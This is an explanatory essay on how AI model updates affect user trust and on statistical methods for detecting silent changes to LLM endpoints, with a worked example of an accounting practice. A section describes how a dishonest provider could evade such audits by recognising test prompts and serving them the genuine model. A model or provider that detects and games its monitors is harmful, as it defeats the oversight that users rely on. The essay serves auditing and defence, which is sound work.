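Update opacity is the difficulty of understanding why a new version of an AI system answers differently from the previous one. It differs from the black-box problem, which concerns how one version reaches its answers. A tool that explains the current version's diagnosis does not explain why the previous version disagreed. Hatherley expects update opacity to prolong the period after an update in which users make more mistakes. He also thinks that tired users may defer to the new version simply because it is new.

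Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways the problem can arise. The developer may have kept no usable record of the change. The record may exist but be inaccessible when the user needs it, as when a doctor in an emergency has no time to read the documentation. Or the user may read it and find it too technical to act on. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes that exceed set thresholds.

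One objection is that human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and that medical guidelines change for reasons many doctors don't know. Hatherley replies that such changes cause trouble among people too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the rules on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many healthcare workers confused and distrustful.

He still thinks AI systems are worse, for three reasons. A human expert can answer questions about why her advice has changed. Her advice is also more stable, whereas a minor update can change a model's output greatly. And one model may affect millions of decisions, far more than any one expert does.

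The first reason needs some qualification for language models, which will explain their answers when asked. But the new version has no record of how the old one reached its answer. If the adviser pastes in last month's advice and asks why the new advice differs, she will get the new version's guess about the old version's reasoning. That guess may still help her if it cites a section of the statute that she can look up.

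The three remedies Hatherley considers specifically for updates include making them more compatible, even though this reduces accuracy, and issuing an update card. The card would tell users how a model's accuracy, training data, biases and typical mistakes had changed. He objects that developers could hardly write one every other day, that readers might find it overwhelming, and that it would describe the model in general without explaining why its answer had changed in a particular case.

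The last objection matters less to someone like the adviser. She can sensibly follow the assistant without knowing why it reasons as it does, as long as she knows which answers to check. A card with the line "more mistakes on depreciation than the previous version" would have prevented both errors in her letters. But the provider would have to know about those mistakes, and its tests may not cover the questions she asks.

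The third remedy is to give a doctor a comparative explanation of why the program gave this patient one diagnosis when its predecessor gave a similar patient another. Hatherley calls these explanations bi-factual because both events happened. He worries that software for producing them would only approximate the models' reasoning, as existing explanation tools do. He cites research in which such tools produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. A plausible explanation of an update could therefore make users trust the update too much. Hatherley concludes that, for now, a model simple enough for its users to understand may often be the best choice in high-stakes work.

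### Why old levels of trust persist

When people quickly learn whether an AI system was right, they adjust fairly well. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question. Within a few rounds, they relied on a language model's advice according to how accurate it was. Such feedback may be uncommon, according to the paper, since people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know.

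People who aren't told how good an AI system is may be unable to tell good systems from bad ones. In the lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants made a guess, saw an AI adviser's guess, and could switch to it. The researchers used three advisers of different quality. When they didn't reveal how good the adviser was, participants whose guess differed from the AI's switched about equally often for all three. When they did reveal it, participants relied less on the two weaker advisers and about as much as before on the best one.

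Nobody in that experiment had their adviser replaced halfway through. But if people treat good and bad advisers alike, they are unlikely to notice an unannounced switch between them. Users do notice some declines unaided, as the complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 showed, although programmers can check the code they receive by running it.

Even with feedback, people often report no change in their trust. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI to help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Each person completed ten trials of each kind, for a total of 7,200. After every trial they learned whether the AI had been right and then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%.

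The researchers compared these ratings with a standard formula for learning from evidence. If somebody starts with a belief p, which carries as much weight as S past cases, and then sees c correct answers and f wrong ones, the new belief should be:

(S × p + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

On average, people's ratings moved about half as far as the formula recommends. But when Biswas and colleagues looked only at the ratings that changed, these had moved almost the full distance (a slope of 0.95, where 1 would match the formula). The overall average combined these with a larger number of ratings that did not change. The researchers caution that selecting only the ratings that changed may make people look like better learners than they are.

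People who leave their rating of an AI unchanged after seeing a new answer aren't necessarily stubborn. Suppose someone believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, with as much confidence as if they had seen ten cases. One more correct answer should raise their estimate to 81.8%, and many people would leave their rating at 80%. One wrong answer should lower it to 72.7%, so rounding is a less plausible explanation if their rating stays at 80%.

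The formula also shows why an experienced user may adjust too slowly after an update, even if she reasons perfectly. The experiment did not include an update, but the accounting practice's numbers can illustrate one. Its staff have checked 400 answers and found 98% of them correct. After a silent update, they check 20 more and find three wrong. If they give all 400 old cases full weight, their estimate falls only to 97.4%. If they knew that the model had changed and gave the old record the weight of just 20 cases, it would fall to 91.5%. The first estimate is rational given what the staff know, since three mistakes in 20 could be bad luck if the system were the same, but they go wrong because nobody has told them about the update.

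### Trusting too much and too little

People can also make the opposite mistake and lose so much trust that they reject good advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written descriptions, with 20 doctors in each version of the experiment. They first chose a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI's choice and could switch to it. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

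If the AI was right and a doctor had initially disagreed with it, the doctor rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. If the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers kept the AI's underlying reliability constant, so much of the variation in trust did not reflect any change in the AI. A few mistakes in a row could have lowered a doctor's trust as much as a real decline in reliability would have.

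But the researchers did not assign trust levels at random. Doctors who reported low trust may also have been more confident in their own judgment, which could explain some of the rejections. The experiment shows that doctors with low trust rejected good advice more often, but not that a single error makes doctors overreact.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to correct both underreliance and overreliance. They showed users an explanation supporting the AI's advice when trust was low, and reasons the advice might be wrong when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% across the doctors and a group of laypeople answering science questions. Making people pause before deciding reduced overreliance but not underreliance. A provider could use either method just after an update, when its users' trust still reflects the previous version.

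After an update, knowing where an AI system makes mistakes would help people more than distrusting it in general. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that accuracy fell when AI systems gave misleading advice, from 51.2% to 34.0% among non-experts answering questions about art and from 51.0% to 43.9% among professionals doing a dermatology task. In the art task, the people who were least affected by misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (a correlation of −0.42, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Many of them were apparently resisting the AI in general rather than recognising its mistakes.

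### Whether a notice helps

Users who are notified that a system has been updated have a reason to put less weight on its old record, but the notice alone isn't enough for them to know whether the system is now better or worse. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to such notices. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites an experiment by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) as evidence that merely telling people about a model update can help restore their trust after the model has failed. That is welcome if the update fixed the problem, but otherwise the notice could encourage people to rely on a system that still fails.

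Solomon and colleagues tested whether people can judge an update when they see the old and new versions side by side. Their 280 participants trained a software agent that moved around a grid. The agent earned points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls and lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the researchers offered a new version that best matched the corrections. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse.

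One group of 69 received only a notice that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically. The other three groups watched both versions play and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board participants had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the most revealing board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. A habit of assuming that updates help may explain part of this. But these participants also saw misleading evidence, because a version that is worse overall can still be better on one board. An adviser would make the same mistake if she tested the new assistant only on the question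 the old one had got wrong, saw a correct answer, and concluded that the update was an improvement.

Participants rated both kinds of comparison about equally satisfying (4.90 for the most revealing board and 4.98 for the familiar one). Asking users whether an explanation of an update was helpful would therefore not have shown which comparison worked.

The group that received only a notice had the weakest agents, which scored 8.1 on average, compared with 9.8 for those who saw the most revealing boards. This result can't show whether notices help, because that group could not refuse an update. The updates that group received improved the agent's average performance 65% of the time, so people who accept every update will often be right, which may be how they form the habit of accepting them.

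The grid game had a known scoring system, and the researchers could calculate which board would reveal most. An adviser can't make that calculation, but for the same purpose she can use old questions that the two versions answer differently. If the new version says a client's van no longer qualifies for a deduction, she can look up the rule to find out which version is right. A few cases like this would show her where to start checking again.

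## Testing from outside whether the served model has changed

An adviser can compare two versions of her AI assistant only if she knows it has changed. If the provider doesn't announce the change, she has to infer it from the answers, and comparing one old answer with one new one isn't enough.

A language model chooses each token partly at random. It calculates the probabilities from a score for every possible token and a setting called temperature, T:

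probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Near zero it almost always picks the first, but answers can vary even then. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the calculation. Identical requests may also go to different processors.

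An unchanged model may therefore give different answers to the same question, and a changed one may repeat the old answer, so the tester has to find out how often each answer comes up. If the assistant used to answer "yes" to a question 90% of the time, a single "no" today would be unremarkable, but five or more in ten tries would happen by chance only about once in 600 times.

How good such a test is depends on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of unchanged models it flags, and its power, which is the share of changed models it flags. Researchers often set the false-alarm rate at 5% and then see how much power they can get.

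### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an endpoint's answers with a reference set. The reference answers can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. For an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, they can also come from a copy that the tester runs. The test has four steps:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around ten answers to each from both sources. The researchers used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for up to 50 tokens of continuation.
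2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference set to the average for pairs within the new set, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs. The result is a distance between the two sets.
4. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, report a difference.

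To illustrate the third step, suppose each answer is either "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 50% of the time. Two reference answers match 82% of the time, two endpoint answers match 50% of the time, and one answer from each matches 50% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. If both answered "yes" equally often, the distance would be zero, apart from chance.

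Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. They had quantised some, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save computing costs, and watermarked others, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test's median power was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half of the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not. A tester therefore doesn't necessarily need prompts on the subject of the update.

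In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. False alarms alone would have produced one or two such results. Each test cost less than a dollar.

The test is much weaker when only some requests go to a different model. If a share s of requests does, the distance is multiplied by s². In the example, sending half of the requests to the new model would lower the distance from 0.32 to 0.08. In the worst hour of Anthropic's misrouting in 2025, when 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, the distance would have been under 3% of its full size.

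Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test weak against some complete replacements too. It flagged quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Simpler methods also failed. Software trained to recognise models by their style did no better than guessing at telling a quantised model from the original. When asked what it was, a model revealed its family and developer at best, and a system prompt could make it claim to be a different model.

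### Ranking one answer among a hundred

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the endpoint but requires testers to have their own copy of the model. The researchers send the endpoint 100 ordinary user questions and have their copy answer each one 100 times.

The copy then scores every answer by how unexpected its words are. Each token's score is the logarithm of its position in the copy's list of likely next tokens, so the most likely token scores 0 and the tenth most likely scores 2.3. The answer's score is the average across its tokens. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the copy's 100 answers when they are ordered by score. Over 100 questions, the ranks should spread evenly. If they bunch at one end, the endpoint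 is probably serving something else.

The researchers varied the share of replaced requests from none to all. On average, the ranking test detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma model 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Gao's test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma or Mistral, which differ less from the originals.

Both tests raised more false alarms than the intended 5% when the same model ran on a different type of graphics processor. The ranking test flagged the model in 5.8% to 9.4% of trials, and Gao's test in 8.4% to 14.2%. Zhu and colleagues also found that Gao's test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint every time because its answers lacked a leading space. After they restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time.

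The accounting practice can't use the ranking test if its assistant runs on a closed model such as GPT or Claude, because the practice can't get a copy of the model.

### Reading the probabilities

Some providers will return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, which makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 40% to 42%. A tester who sees only answers would need about 9,500 from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing. With the probabilities, a few requests could be enough, provided the token's probability normally fluctuates by much less than two percentage points.

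Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this, average each token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability), and compare the averages with earlier ones. As in Gao's test, they shuffle the earlier and later results together to see how large a difference chance could produce.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. The smallest fine-tuning change was one training step on one conversation, and the smallest pruning change removed about one weight in a thousand. Log-probability tracking detected both kinds of change well, while Gao's test did equally well only when about half of the weights had been removed. No method was good at detecting small changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and alters a model much less.

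Across all the altered models, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 for telling changed models from unchanged ones. A test of 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878, and the confidence intervals overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra test. But at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tracking would cost only $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao's prompts.

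Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on 189 real endpoints from ten providers for over four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely by provider, with 2.2 at Fireworks and zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate, those 19 would have had about six changes, so they were probably more stable than most.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 changes were real. The researchers counted a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule should exclude most false alarms but could also miss small changes. When the researchers asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Two other providers didn't reply.

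Many customers can't use this method. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic's endpoints did not return them in March 2025.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get much of the same sensitivity from answers alone. Their method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are tied or almost tied.

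At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each appear half the time. If an update opens a gap of 0.05 between their scores, the higher-scoring token appears 99.3% of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same gap would raise its share only to 51.2%. The tie matters as much as the low temperature, because at 0.01 a token that already led by a full point would appear practically every time both before and after the update.

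The paper gives a general formula for how much an answer reveals about a small change. For two tokens it reduces to:

signal = p × (1 − p) × (d ÷ T)²

Here p is the probability of one of the tokens and d is the shift in the gap. At a tie, p × (1 − p) stays at 0.25 as the temperature falls, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 makes the signal 10,000 times stronger. Without a tie, p × (1 − p) shrinks much faster than the other factor grows, so the signal disappears.

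Exact ties can occur because computers round the scores, and small variations in the calculation can tip a near-tie either way. To find prompts that produce ties or near-ties, the tester sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps any that get more than one answer. A tied prompt is kept 75% of the time. The tester then sends five of the kept prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, the tester sends those five only three times each.

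The simplest decision rule reports a change whenever an answer appears in one set but not the other. With two tied tokens, three answers are all the same 25% of the time, so at least one of five prompts would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. In their experiments, the researchers instead average the differences across the prompts. An unchanged model would give three identical answers on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

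On a larger set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The nearest method that also used only the model's answers, a version of Gao's test at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67, about 30 times as much. Four of B3IT's designers also created the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on up to 78% with more effort. On two others, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token.

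Over 23 days of daily monitoring, eight of 53 endpoints from an earlier list showed lasting changes. At that rate, each endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, but the endpoints and thresholds were different and 23 days is a short time. One change matched an entry in a public changelog, which showed that on 29 January 2026 Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different Mistral model with 14 billion. Customers who missed the entry would have seen the same model name as before.

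### Repeated checks and false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable for a single test but becomes a nuisance when the test is run regularly. A practice that tested its endpoint every week would get about 2.6 false alarms a year. If real changes occurred 0.86 times a year and the test caught all of them, three out of four alarms would still be false. Hourly tests would produce more than 400 false alarms a year. With weekly testing, confirming each alarm by repeating the test with fresh answers would reduce false alarms to about one every eight years.

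*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours, using the same prompts each time. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the system measures how far the new answers are from a baseline set. It reports a change only when the combined evidence from successive comparisons passes a threshold. After reporting a change, it uses the latest answers as the new baseline.

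The researchers tested the method by secretly altering a model they served themselves. It detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and quantisation at the next check. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. The tests produced no false alarms, but they were short, and the paper gives no general false-alarm rate.

The table shows what the practice would need for each method.

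| Method | Requests to the endpoint per check | Can it test a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | About 250 | Yes, if the practice has saved earlier answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 | No, it needs a local copy |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | Only if the provider returns log-probabilities |
| B3IT | 15 | Yes, if the practice can find border inputs and set the temperature |
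| Stability Monitor | 800 | Yes |

### What an alarm leaves open

All these methods look for any change in the answers, but many changes, such as the missing space in Mistral's answers, make no difference to a tax adviser. In December 2025, Stability Monitor raised an alarm about an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it didn't show whether the answers had become worse.

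The size of the distance is also a poor guide to how much the advice has changed. An update that rephrased every answer without changing the advice would produce a large distance, while one that made the assistant wrong only about depreciation might barely alter its continuations of Wikipedia articles. After an alarm, the practice should test the assistant's accuracy on cases from its own work.

The absence of an alarm does not show that the assistant is still reliable, since drift can make an unchanged model's answers wrong. A method that reads only the first token could also miss a change that just shortens answers.

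Testing the endpoint also misses changes to the harness of a product that people access another way. Sending the letter "x" directly to the model's endpoint would have revealed none of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026. An accountant who uses a tax-software company's assistant couldn't find out by testing the endpoint that the company had added new instructions.

Gao's test needs only text, so she could run it on the finished product. But she might have to enter 250 questions by hand, and would have to keep saved facts and earlier conversations from affecting the answers.

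### Providers that recognise the test

A dishonest provider could try to recognise test requests and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues describe how it might compare incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, or store the genuine model's replies in advance. It could also mix the genuine model with a substitute, or stop returning the information that a test needs. The researchers simulated some of these attacks but did not catch a company using them.

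A provider could easily recognise some tests, because few ordinary customers send the letter "x" every hour and ask for one token. The ranking test is harder to spot because it uses real users' questions and asks each only once, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works. For Gao's test, the practice could take questions from its own closed files, remove the clients' details, and keep the questions secret.

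Chauvin and colleagues argue that cheating would be risky for a provider, because inconsistencies could appear elsewhere and would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. But providers can obstruct a test without cheating. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there, although they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

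A provider could instead prove which model it is running. A cryptographic proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes several minutes to produce, which is far too slow for a chatbot. Special hardware called a trusted execution environment can confirm, with less overhead, which software is running inside it. Both methods require the provider's cooperation, and neither would show whether the model was good at tax.

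### One monitor for many users

Thousands of customers may use the same endpoint, so it would be wasteful for each to monitor it separately. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour would cost about $26 a year. By contrast, DailyBench, which ran benchmark questions on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Leshin and colleagues publish Stability Monitor's results on a website called Stability Arena, where customers can compare companies that serve the same model. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint for the Kimi K2 model produced an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, produced none. The site also shows how much each company's answers differ from all the others'. Most of the researchers belong to Project VAIL, which runs the site, so the alarms would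 be more credible if outsiders checked them.

A shared monitor may not get the same service as a particular customer. During Anthropic's misrouting, for example, a monitor's requests could all have reached healthy servers while some of the practice's did not. A provider might also recognise the monitor's account and give it better service.

Even so, a public alarm could save the practice most of the work of watching for changes. The practice would still have to find out which endpoint its assistant uses and, after an alarm, test the assistant on its own tax questions. If the practice buys the assistant from a software company, that company is better placed to run the monitor, because it knows the endpoint and records its own changes to the harness.

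## How many checked cases detect a decline or restore trust

After an alarm or an announced update, the accounting practice has to check a fresh batch of tax answers. Suppose the assistant's error rate used to be 2%, and the partners would stop relying on it at 4%. The number of answers they need to check depends on whether they want to find out if the rate has risen or to get evidence that it is still below 4%. A small test can easily miss a rise, so finding none is not evidence that the rate is still below 4%.

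### Testing after a known change

In the simplest test, staff check n answers and accept the new version only if all of them are right. An assistant with a 4% error rate gets each answer right with a probability of 0.96, so its chance of getting n right in a row is 0.96ⁿ. To keep that chance to 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.96 = 73.4

The practice therefore needs 74 answers without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 4%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a shortcut. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 74 answers, that gives 4.05%.

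Even a good assistant usually fails this test. If its error rate is still 2%, its chance of 74 correct answers in a row is 0.98⁷⁴, or about 22%. The practice can make the test fairer by allowing a few errors, but then it has to check more answers.

| Answers checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a 4% assistant passes | Chance that a 2% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 117 | 1 | 5% | 32% |
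| 452 | 11 | 5% | 80% |

A test for a rise starts from the opposite assumption, that the rate is still 2%, and raises an alarm only if the errors are too numerous to be bad luck. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4%, the usual formula is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. With 390 answers, the practice would raise the alarm at 13 or more errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, the exact false-alarm rate is 5.3% and the exact power is 78%.

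This alarm would miss an assistant at 4% about one time in five. The test suits routine checks, when nobody has reason to think anything has changed. After a change of model, the practice has no record with the new version, so it makes more sense to require evidence that it is good enough.

The formula also treats the old 2% as exact, but it is an estimate from 400 answers. If staff compare those 400 with 390 new ones and allow for random variation in both samples, they have only about a 50% chance of detecting a doubling. To raise that to 80%, they would need about 900 answers from each version.

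Large declines are much easier to detect. If the practice checks 41 answers and raises an alarm at three or more errors, it would detect a rise in the error rate to 10% about 79% of the time, again with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. A morning's checking can detect a large decline fairly reliably, though it can't show that the assistant is as good as before.

### Watching continuously with a CUSUM chart

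Silent updates and drift give the practice no date on which to run a test. It could check a few answers every week and add up the results each quarter, but Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that combining surgeons' results over long periods can delay the detection of a decline. They recommend a version of the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which updates a score after every case:

new score = old score + points for the latest answer, or 0 if the sum is negative

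The points measure how much better the result fits an error rate of 4% than one of 2%. An error is twice as likely at 4%, so it adds ln(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 0.693. A correct answer is slightly less likely at 4%, so it changes the score by ln(0.96 ÷ 0.98) = −0.0206. The practice raises an alarm when the score reaches 7.

One error raises the score as much as 34 correct answers lower it. The score cannot fall below zero, which prevents a long good record from hiding a new decline. Without this floor, 1,000 answers at a 2% error rate would leave the score at about −6 on average, and a worse version would have to raise it by that much before it turned positive.

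If the error rate rises to 4%, each answer adds an average of 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 points, so the total reaches the alarm threshold of 7 after roughly 880 answers. At 10%, each answer adds an average of 0.0508 points and the alarm comes after about 140 answers. If staff check 20 answers a week, they will need about 44 weeks to detect a rise to 4% and about seven weeks to detect a rise to 10%.

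*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average gap between false alarms is at least e raised to the threshold, or about 1,100 answers for a threshold of 7. This bound is very cautious. A fuller calculation for this chart, which allows for the floor and the size of each step, gives an average gap of around 200,000 answers, or nearly two centuries at 20 answers a week.

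The practice would do better with a threshold of 3. It would detect a rise to 4% after only about 290 answers and a rise to 10% after about 60, and false alarms would still be more than 3,000 answers apart.

Detection is slow because each tax answer provides little evidence. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that when false alarms must be very rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly the logarithm of the gap between false alarms, divided by the average evidence per case. For a rise from 2% to 4%, that evidence is the 0.0079 points given above. By contrast, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a language model starts making things up within a text. It estimates about 3.5 points of evidence per token, enough in theory to detect the change within one or two tokens.

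*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that surgeons' charts can also include a second score to detect improvement. But with a threshold of 7, detecting a fall in an AI assistant's error rate from 2% to 1% would take roughly 2,200 checked answers, so an adviser could go on underrating a better assistant for years.

### Tests that stay valid at every look

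A CUSUM chart will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and so will an ordinary test that staff keep repeating.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, offer a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, such as 5%, however often staff look. It has three steps:

1. Use the old record to calculate an upper limit on the old error rate.
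2. After each new answer or batch, calculate a lower limit on the new error rate, using a method whose limits hold at all times together.
3. Raise an alarm if the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The tolerance lets the practice ignore changes too small to matter. Abraham Wald's older sequential test also allows checking the data repeatedly, but it requires knowing the relevant probability distributions. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works without knowing them and stays valid if the error rate drifts gradually.

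This protection makes a small increase in the rate harder to detect. The upper limit from the practice's 400 old answers is about 3.9%, so even with no tolerance, staff would have to show that the new rate is above 3.9%. That is nearly hopeless if the true rate is 4%. The test would work much better for a jump to 10%, or for a hospital with tens of thousands of past cases.

The test also averages all new cases since monitoring began, so a year of good answers can hide a recent decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests detects a decline. This makes recent declines easier to find but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

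### How much of the old record to keep

So far the old record has served only as a benchmark. But if an update was minor, the 400 old answers may still say something about the new version. The practice can count them at a reduced weight w, between 0 and 1:

estimated error rate = (1 + w × old errors + new errors) ÷ (2 + w × old answers + new answers)

The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which initially treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one wrong answer and one right one. Medical statisticians call this weighting of old results a power prior and use it to include data from earlier trials. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* interprets the weight as the share of old patients included in the new study, so a weight of one tenth would keep 40 of the practice's 400 answers.

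Suppose staff check 50 answers from the new version and find two errors.

| Weight | Old answers kept | Estimated error rate | Probability that the rate is below 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2.4% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 2.8% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.1% | 54% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.8% | 33% |

The same 50 answers can therefore justify relying on the assistant or abandoning it, depending on how much weight earlier results are given. If those results kept their full weight, the estimated error rate would stay below 4% even with nine errors in the 50 new answers.

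The estimate at zero weight is higher than the 4% that staff observed because the uniform prior gives very high error rates the same probability as low ones. Jeffreys's prior, another common choice meant to be neutral, would give 4.9%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, discuss how such priors lead to different estimates when an event has not yet occurred, and recommend using real prior information openly. The practice might reasonably start by assuming that a new model from the same provider is unlikely to be wrong half the time.

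A particular weight could be justified using the six criteria that the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed for using patients from earlier trials. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* says reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes cite them. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* looked at how 23 trials had applied such criteria. Seventeen considered whether the treatment was the same, 15 whether doctors had evaluated it in the same way, and only four whether the same kinds of patients were eligible.

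For a tax assistant, the treatment corresponds to the model and its harness, the patients to the questions, and the evaluation to how strictly staff judged the answers. A repair to the serving software might justify a weight near 1 once staff have confirmed that the answers look normal, but a different model behind the same alias would justify a weight near 0.

If a change affects only some questions, the practice should discount its old answers to those questions more than the rest. For example, after a reform of the tax on foreign income, it could drop the 40 old answers on that subject and keep the other 360 at full weight.

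None of this gives an exact number, and *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reports that the main criticism of the method is that the weight is hard to choose. The practice can at least calculate the result with several weights, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recommends. If the practice would rely on the assistant with a weight of 0.5 but not with 0.1, it needs to check more new answers.

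It should also choose the weight before seeing the new results, or the partners may pick whichever weight lets them keep the assistant. The FDA published draft guidance on such methods in January 2026. Ji (2026) writes in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies that borrow outside data should justify it and work out in advance how often their design would give wrong results.

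*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* argues that borrowing outside data typically cannot increase a trial's power if the trial must strictly limit false positives. An old record that makes a good new version more likely to pass the practice's check also makes a bad one more likely to pass.

### Putting the same questions to both versions

The practice can save more work by giving both versions the same questions. If each version gets a different set, one may do worse just because its set was harder. With a shared set, staff can ignore every question that both versions get right or both get wrong.

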